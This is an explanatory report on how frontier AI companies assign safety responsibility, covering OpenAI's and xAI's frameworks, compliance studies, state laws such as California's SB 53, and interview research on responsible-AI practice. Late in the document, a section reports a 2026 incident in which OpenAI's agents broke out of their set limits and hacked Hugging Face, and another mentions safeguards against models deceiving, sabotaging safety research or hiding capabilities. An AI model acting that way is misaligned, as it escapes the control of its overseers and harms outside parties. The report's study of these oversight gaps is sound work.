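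NVIDIA's framework is strongest on emergencies. The company promises regular safety drills to test its response plans, and it got the highest scores for escalation procedures and risk culture. In 2025, OpenAI instead gave drills a lower priority, in favour of continually attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. That tests the safeguards, but it may not show whether the right person would respond to an emergency outside working hours.

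Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils, including the AGI Safety Council, that would review the company's decisions. In version 3.0, the company replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still do this work, but outsiders can no longer tell which of them should have reviewed a given model.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High threshold, meaning it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If so, the group also assesses a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different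 conditions of release.

The chief executive, or a designate, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

On paper, different people recommend, decide and reverse decisions, but the group that recommends is not fully independent of the person who decides. The chief executive or the designee appoints the group's members and chair, and chooses whether to renew members' one-year terms. Members can still object, but they would be objecting to the person who decides whether they stay. The chair settles any final decisions the group has to make. OpenAI also states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

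The group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models and settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. The second power matters because a model outside the framework does not have to go through the process. Fortune (2025) reported that when version 2 appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the document, and noted that nobody had strictly required it to.

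It is less clear how the board would know when to step in. Its committee can demand reports, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the committee before a release or whenever the chief executive rejects the group's advice. If the group recommended two more weeks of testing and the chief executive released the model that afternoon, the board could reverse the decision only after finding out, and by then people would already be using the model.

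OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. An engineer could therefore find out that leadership had overruled the group, and raise it as a concern. This check is useful, but it depends on someone thinking to ask.

Version 2 of the framework doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness. It assigns oversight of the framework to the advisory group "in partnership with the safety organization leader", but doesn't describe that leader's powers. The earlier version set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's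 zero for an executive risk officer is therefore a fair score for the document, even though the company advertised for such a person in December 2025.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

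The other provision concerns a higher threshold, Critical, at which a model could create a new kind of severe threat. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the rule doesn't name who decides whether they are adequate. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described the safeguards for it. No rewritten framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on the company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*. OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to update the framework first, so it broke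 no promise by doing things in this order.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added another document to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document is in some ways more precise about who is responsible, but it mostly assigns responsibility to companies rather than people.

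Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The document doesn't explain whether the directors could stop a release in Europe if they disagreed with OpenAI's chief executive. For release decisions in general, OpenAI refers readers to the decision-making appendix of its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that a model "may be approved" for internal use, but doesn't name who approves it.

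The two documents also cover different risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the new document. Under the older appendix, the advisory group assesses only the categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so the appendix doesn't clearly assign manipulation to anyone. The new document mentions the group's recommendations on accepting risks in general, so the group probably handles manipulation too. The older document defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new one includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The older document's rules on who decides were therefore written for far larger harms than some the new document covers, such as a few hundred deaths.

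This framework lists the Head of Preparedness as one of seven people or groups who may propose changes to it. The legal department manages updates. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", and OpenAI promises to publish its reasons within 30 days. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the advisory group and then to the chief executive. Lawyers therefore manage one account of OpenAI's risk process while safety staff advise on the other, so the two could well become inconsistent.

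### What "may" does to a promise

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows how much a company can change with small words. The draft framework that xAI (2025) published in February described what the company "would" do, for example that Grok would apply heightened safeguards to requests with a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence. In August, xAI (2025) introduced its finished version as an outline of the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize".

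Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February and August texts. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it may give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of what it publishes. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it "may" do so. The researchers lowered xAI's scores for outside testing, escalation procedures and information sharing.

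Suppose xAI's staff learn that a user is close to building a weapon, and nobody calls the police for a week. Under the February text, the company has broken its commitment, and an employee or journalist could point to the sentence. Under the August text, it has complied, because the text says only that the company "may" call the police. Making the call optional also affects responsibility inside the company, because perhaps nobody was supposed to make it, whereas somebody has failed if a required call isn't made.

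The February document was only a draft, so xAI could argue that it never made these promises. But xAI also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. By then it had released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues note had exceeded those thresholds in cybersecurity tests. xAI gave no public reason that would let an outsider judge whether it made the changes because it had learned something or to avoid an inconvenient rule.

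Companies have decent reasons to want discretion. Some alarms are false, good outside testers may be busy, and a rigid rule can force a company to do something silly. A company could keep that flexibility by promising to call the police unless a named person records a reason not to. This would take little effort and leave someone accountable for any exception. Instead, most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for pausing development of a dangerous model.

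### Frameworks from 2026, and companies without one

The twelve-company study is somewhat out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the scores above don't apply to its current policy. Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

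xAI has revised its framework twice since the study's comparison. In December 2025, xAI (2025) referred to two general standards for managing AI risk and to testing practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. When xAI (2026) updated the document in June, it kept the two standards in the corresponding sentence but left out the forum and its testing practices. The change is small, but it again makes the text less specific about testing.

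Chinese developers were missing from the study because they had not published frameworks. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised in Seoul to publish them, as had Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, but none of the six had done so when Stelling and colleagues made their list. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, so the study can't show who can stop a release at DeepSeek. METR's list of published policies has the same twelve companies as the study, so comparisons of written roles mostly cover American companies.

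### Doing more, or less, than the document promises

A company may have good arrangements that it doesn't publish, such as OpenAI's risk lead. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council to bring outside security practitioners into contact with its teams, but neither of its frameworks mentions such a body. The May 2026 framework says only that OpenAI may consult outside experts. Yet in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, had begun assessing the company's models and safeguards from within. Anyone who read only the framework would underestimate what OpenAI was doing by then.

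A company can also do less than its documents promise. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, despite having committed to share such results. Published frameworks may also not show whether a company has enough staff to carry them out. The xAI critic ailabwatch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the company had only a few safety staff and couldn't have carried out demanding safety measures anyway.

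These differences can change a ranking. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI set out to measure how explicit companies' written frameworks were. Meta's was more explicit than Google DeepMind's, and they gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A commitment may be inadequate even if the company keeps it. The study gives credit for thresholds that may be too high to catch a dangerous model, and for outside auditors who may lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They argue that a low score still matters because companies should publish these arrangements, and because a low-scoring framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management.

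That is a fair criticism of the documents, but it is weaker evidence about what the companies do. A company could gain points by adding a committee that never meets. It could also lose points without changing its practice. A detailed promise creates legal risk, especially now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might delete a commitment that the safety staff still honour.

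## Do companies keep to their published policies?

Companies' promises are public, but most of the evidence about their conduct comes from the companies themselves. This limits every comparison so far between what they promised and what they did. Governments have begun to make some of the promises enforceable, which may change how companies write their policies as well as how they behave.

### Promises to the White House

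In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products.

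Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own published documents showed that it had met it. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

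The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten 41%. Scores varied about as much between the eight commitments as between the companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
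| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The lowest figure is 23% in Wang and colleagues' results but 17% in their summary, because Palantir has a full score in the results table and zero elsewhere in the paper. Whichever figure is right, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing about protecting model weights that earned a point. The highest figure is inflated because many companies got full scores for marking audio and images without making any models that produce them. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

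The indicator most relevant to risk functions is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, and both had made trust and safety assessments part of their launch preparations and authorised the teams to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero, but by then both had safety frameworks that gave other safety staff a role in decisions, so their scores are weak evidence about their risk functions as a whole.

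Some of the points were also easy to earn. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about the encryption, but they credited any constructive step, even where the company's other conduct conflicted with the goal, because the White House had never defined what protecting children would involve.

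The study can't show that the White House commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models just as thoroughly without a request from the White House.

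### Whistleblowing in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and then asked seven outside experts to grade them. The grade for governance and accountability is based on four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure and whether it puts safety ahead of profit. The other three cover whistleblowing, so the grade mostly measures whether employees can safely report a problem. A different part of the index covers who can stop a release.

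Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), failed.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had either described theirs in the institute's survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The reviewers thought the better policies made it fairly easy to report a concern, including a breach of the safety framework. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they would investigate a report and check that the system worked, so an engineer could report a concern without knowing who would read it or what that person had to do next.

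The reviewers also compared the policies with what had happened to people who spoke up, and found inconsistencies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement barring a person from disparaging the company. This is some of the best available evidence of decoupling at AI developers, because it compares written rules with conduct that the companies did not choose to publicise. The evidence is still limited, since several of the cases are allegations and some have little to do with AI risk. The Alibaba case, for example, concerned retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

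### Silence counts as failure

Under the scoring rules that Wang and colleagues used, a developer gets a point for its programme to catch employees who might steal model weights only if it describes the programme publicly, for example on its website. A developer with an equally good programme gets no point if it keeps the programme private, perhaps to avoid helping thieves.

Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies only on public information because companies control their own scores, and a company that makes a public promise should show how it kept it. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, so companies could in principle fulfil the other seven in private. This objection is strongest for the protection of model weights, where secrecy has a real security purpose. The score in that area is the lowest in the study, but it is also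 the weakest evidence of what companies actually do. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company published something on every indicator in that area, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

A lack of reported problems can also make a company look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. But a company could also have no reported retaliation because its staff were afraid to speak up and no journalists were watching it. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

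The 53% average in the White House study is therefore the share of promises for which companies had published evidence of doing something relevant. The share they actually kept could be higher, because companies do things they don't publish, or lower, because a published document may describe a practice that has lapsed. Reviewers with access to internal evidence, as METR had in its reviews of Anthropic, can judge more accurately what companies do, but very few developers have allowed such access.

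### What California requires

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. That changed in California with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than the earlier bill.

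The main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and limits that risk,
- uses outside assessors,
- secures unreleased model weights,
- responds to safety incidents,
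- manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

It must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure all this happens. The company chooses those practices, and the law doesn't require a risk lead, a veto or an internal auditor.

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law prohibits misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework.

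The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For any company large enough to be covered, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would probably cost it more in lawsuits and lost customers than the fine. But a company is unlikely to delay a profitable model by a month just to avoid the fine.

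The law also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes a risk lead and her staff. A product engineer who notices that the company skipped a required test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

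Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the state checks their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risk. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that risk management, and must not also run the business activities that create the risk. Someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the whole process is adequate.

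This is close to the three lines model with a board on top. It would also prevent one person from both approving a release and independently challenging it. A signatory that adopts the four assignments can presume that it has complied with the code, but it may adapt them to its own structure and try to satisfy the code in another way. The code also requires signatories to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

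Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, so a breach could cost far more in Europe than in California.

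New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same basic template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Hochul's office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

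Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also requires large developers to publish a framework covering internal governance, and it adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first US law to require such audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But before the signing, MS Law Group expected most of the operational requirements to begin by 2028.

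These audits check compliance, so they may not show whether a developer ran the right tests. They would still be an improvement, because outsiders usually can't tell now whether the company ran its tests.

How long the state laws will last is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most capable models. A company that expects the federal government to override a state law has less reason to reorganise its risk work around that law.

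### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

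The Midas Project reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the new model's safety report. It had tested the model for long-range autonomy and found none, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

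Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had topped public tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

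OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it published the clarification with the new model, when the stricter reading would have been most inconvenient. The company could have amended the framework beforehand and given its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, made a similar point, calling the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

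The episode also shows that outsiders can infer little from the existence of a risk function, because the published facts fit both OpenAI's account and its critics'. By OpenAI's account, the Safety Advisory Group did its job by reviewing the evidence and agreeing that the model lacked the relevant ability. If the critics are right, the same group helped the company get around its own rule.

California's Attorney General could settle the matter, but his office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There seems to have been no public enforcement of SB 53 since.

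### An unreported hack and a suit in Florida

SB 53 also didn't cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of the limits set for them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this didn't meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident. The law counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

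Older laws can also apply to a company's statements about safety. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, partly under its law against deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the defendants suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived the public about the dangers of ChatGPT. In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. The state alleges the rest, which would include any warnings inside the company, "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these claims but has yet to prove them. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to demand internal documents, which could reveal more about how warnings are passed on inside OpenAI than any published framework has.

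### Do enforceable policies get better compliance, or vaguer wording?

Supporters of laws that make it illegal for a company to break its published policy expect companies to follow their policies more closely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Sceptics expect companies to protect themselves by promising less. Both predictions are plausible given companies' incentives, but the evidence for either is weak.

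There is hardly any direct evidence that compliance has improved. Nobody measured how often developers followed their frameworks before 2026, so there is no baseline for comparison. The laws have plausibly improved the frameworks themselves, though that doesn't show that companies follow them more closely. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and internal use, and Meta's explains in more detail how its models could cause harm. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* expressly to meet legal requirements.

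The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development. They also criticized the fuller frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted these findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

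Legal risk alone doesn't easily explain when companies changed their policies. xAI changed its promises from "would" to "may" in August 2025, and Google DeepMind removed the names of its review councils that September, both before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI had given itself permission to respond to less careful rivals that April. Lawyers may have expected the law, since the bill was already before the legislature and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU code. But competition explains the weaker pause pledges at least as well, because several companies made their promises depend on what rivals do. A company worried mainly about fines would have little reason to mention rivals. Promises can also be vague when companies face no penalty for breaking them, as the White House commitments were.

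So the frameworks now describe risks more fully, but they are weaker in several places where they would have forced a decision. Legal caution or competition could explain this.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the most concrete evidence for the sceptics' view. An ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's policy gave the company a defence that a clear one would not have, and lawyers at other developers have probably noticed. But a clearer sentence might also have spared OpenAI the accusation, which gives companies a reason to be precise.

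Both predictions could also come true. Suppose a developer keeps 14 of the 20 firm promises in its framework, and a law then makes all 20 enforceable. The company rewrites the six it was breaking, and two it was keeping but found burdensome, as things it "may" do. It then stops doing those two and keeps the other 12 promises. Its compliance rises from 70% to 100%, but the number of safety measures it carries out falls from 14 to 12.

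An auditor who checks only whether the company follows its current framework would report perfect compliance. She would have to compare the new text with the old one to notice that eight promises were missing. California's requirement to publish reasons for material changes makes that comparison easier, but only if the company considers the change material.

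## What staff and companies report: interviews, fieldwork and surveys

Employees often know which company rules people follow and which they ignore. Researchers have been interviewing and surveying them since about 2019, mostly about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on making AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. Responsible AI work overlaps with that of an internal AI risk function, but it usually concerns ordinary systems, such as hiring tools, rather than models that might help someone build a weapon.

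Employees report fairly consistently that companies have created more roles and procedures, but that the people doing the work still lack time, skill and authority. Some company surveys also seem to link missing AI policies to security breaches, though a widely repeated figure of this kind, from IBM, is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### 161 studies of people who work on AI

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies whose researchers had collected evidence from people working on AI in industry.

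Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. They used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, which means observing and questioning people while they work, and only two included controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly summarizes what employees say about their work.

Employees describe a change in how companies organise AI risk work. In studies from before about 2023, the work typically depended on a few motivated individuals. Developers found biases by accident, or looked for them after bad publicity. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than search for harmful biases. In later studies, employees more often described specialist jobs, steering committees, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Some companies also considered good documentation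 when judging employees' performance.

Staff have had too little training and support. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that staff lacked the necessary knowledge, including those whose job was responsible AI. More than 120 also report that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than building and launching products. Teams were understaffed and had to fit their tests into someone else's launch schedule, and managers resisted fixes that would cost money or cause a delay.

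A check can mislead when the people running it lack knowledge. In one of the reviewed studies, from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A company could record this as a completed assessment, and a manager who read the result would gain unjustified confidence in the model.

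The 120 papers are about three quarters of the total, but they don't necessarily represent three quarters of companies, since several research teams may have interviewed staff at the same few large firms. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI also tend to care about it, and employees in almost any department will say they need more colleagues. Executives have less reason to complain, so a survey of more than 1,000 of them in the United States and Europe is a useful check. It found that their companies were still struggling to put published guidelines into practice.

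The change over time is also less certain than it seems, because the older and newer studies mostly involved different people. The best evidence for it comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Their accounts are evidence about attitudes, but a company can take AI ethics more seriously without changing what it releases.

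Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has its own responsible-AI function. All nine had published papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own work. This might have inclined them to see progress. But they also warn that the new roles and committees may amount to symbolic compliance, the pattern that Edelman described in American employment law, so the review is not uniformly favorable to the industry.

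A more serious limitation is that the review contains little evidence about the developers of the most capable models. Most of the studies concern older, predictive AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Employees at start-ups reported even less support than those at large companies, because their employers were trying to survive and had no separate team for the work. Leading AI developers work at something like a start-up's pace but have a large company's money, so it is hard to say which group they resemble more.

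### Staff who thought the rules were for someone else

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to observe this work directly. It found that the risk function at a technology organisation was busy, but almost nobody else there took notice of its work. In 2023, the researchers spent about 22 hours observing three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a member of the governance team worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists.

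The organisation had most of what the guidance on risk functions recommends. Its governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules. The team also coached the data scientists, checked on their progress and answered their questions, and had brought in the researchers to help.

It made very little difference. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team was invited to. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. One developer told the researchers that she would use the risk assessment templates only if she had to. Another team filled them in after doing the work, purely to show clients that it had complied. Asked by the researchers about possible concerns with a project, a data scientist immediately said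 there were none.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Staff had heard so much about AI systems discriminating by race or gender that they thought this was the only problem to consider. If a project involved neither, they saw no reason to think about privacy, safety or other groups of people. Similarly, if a developer's safety framework lists four or five catastrophic risks, an engineer whose project doesn't involve biology or hacking might conclude that the framework doesn't apply to their work.

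In the earlier four-step calculation, staff noticed most hazards and the decision-maker was the weak point. At this organisation, the weak point was the first step, because most staff weren't looking for hazards. A risk lead with a veto would have had few warnings to act on. Making the templates compulsory might not have helped much either, since data scientists did only the minimum when their managers asked them directly.

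The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record. They may have missed informal conversations in which staff discussed risks, and they don't identify a harm that the data scientists overlooked. Some projects carry little risk, and an experienced person may see that quickly. But the data scientist who immediately said there were no concerns had apparently not considered the question, so even a correct answer would have been partly luck.

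The researchers then tried to get people interested by showing them short fictional stories about harm from their own projects. They tried to recruit practitioners who weren't already enthusiasts, and 29 completed the test. Each participant first looked for possible harms in a project without any story, then did a similar task with either two plain AI-written stories or two that the researchers had designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one of the designed stories, a maintenance system gives low priority to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

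On the second task, participants who saw the surprising stories worked for an average of 16.6 minutes and listed 2.3 harms, compared with 8.3 minutes and 1.3 harms for those who saw the plain ones. So some of the indifference may come from a lack of relevant examples, which a company could supply cheaply. But the test lasted about an hour and measured how much thought people gave to harms, not whether they built anything differently. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also have made everyone more diligent than usual.

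### Staff who rejected risky ideas, in a workshop

People can take ethical risks very seriously when someone asks about them at the right time. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) put 15 professionals with experience developing AI products into four teams. Nearly half were user-experience designers or engineers, and the rest included data scientists, business strategists and a product manager. The researchers asked them to imagine working for an educational technology company and to judge six new product ideas.

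Each participant rated an idea on 15 questions about its value, cost, technical difficulty and possible harms. The team then discussed the ratings and placed the idea on a chart of risk against benefit. Each workshop took 90 minutes.

All four teams put the same two ideas in the high-risk, low-benefit corner of the chart. One was a system that would grade teachers using classroom video, test scores and student evaluations. The other would monitor students' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams expected the teacher-grading system to be useful to school administrators, who were the customers. They rejected it mainly because of the danger to teachers, who would neither buy nor use it.

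Participants discussed ethics together with accuracy and cost. They pointed out that nervous students might look like cheats and that nervousness varies between cultures, which would make the exam system unfair, inaccurate and expensive to get right. Such an objection is probably harder for a manager to dismiss than a purely moral one. The teams also liked to fix flawed ideas. One participant suggested turning an automatic essay grader into a tool that shows teachers example essays for comparison, which would keep some of the benefit and remove much of the risk.

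The rejections had no consequences for anyone, because the company was fictional and no manager had already promised the product to a customer. The researchers had also deliberately included bad ideas, based on a database of AI incidents. Their description of the teacher-grading system even mentioned helping school districts lay off weak teachers. Several of the 15 questions were about harm, so participants could hardly avoid the subject. The workshop shows that ordinary product staff can recognise a bad idea, and agree that it is bad, when they follow a procedure that prompts them to.

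The participants gave Jung and colleagues a less encouraging account of their real jobs. Most had no part in deciding which new products their employers would make. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode the "final" decision in favour of ambitious, risky ideas that followed market trends. Senior executives tended to assume that enough effort would solve any technical problem. Start-up teams sometimes had only days to build a first version and dropped ideas that would take longer.

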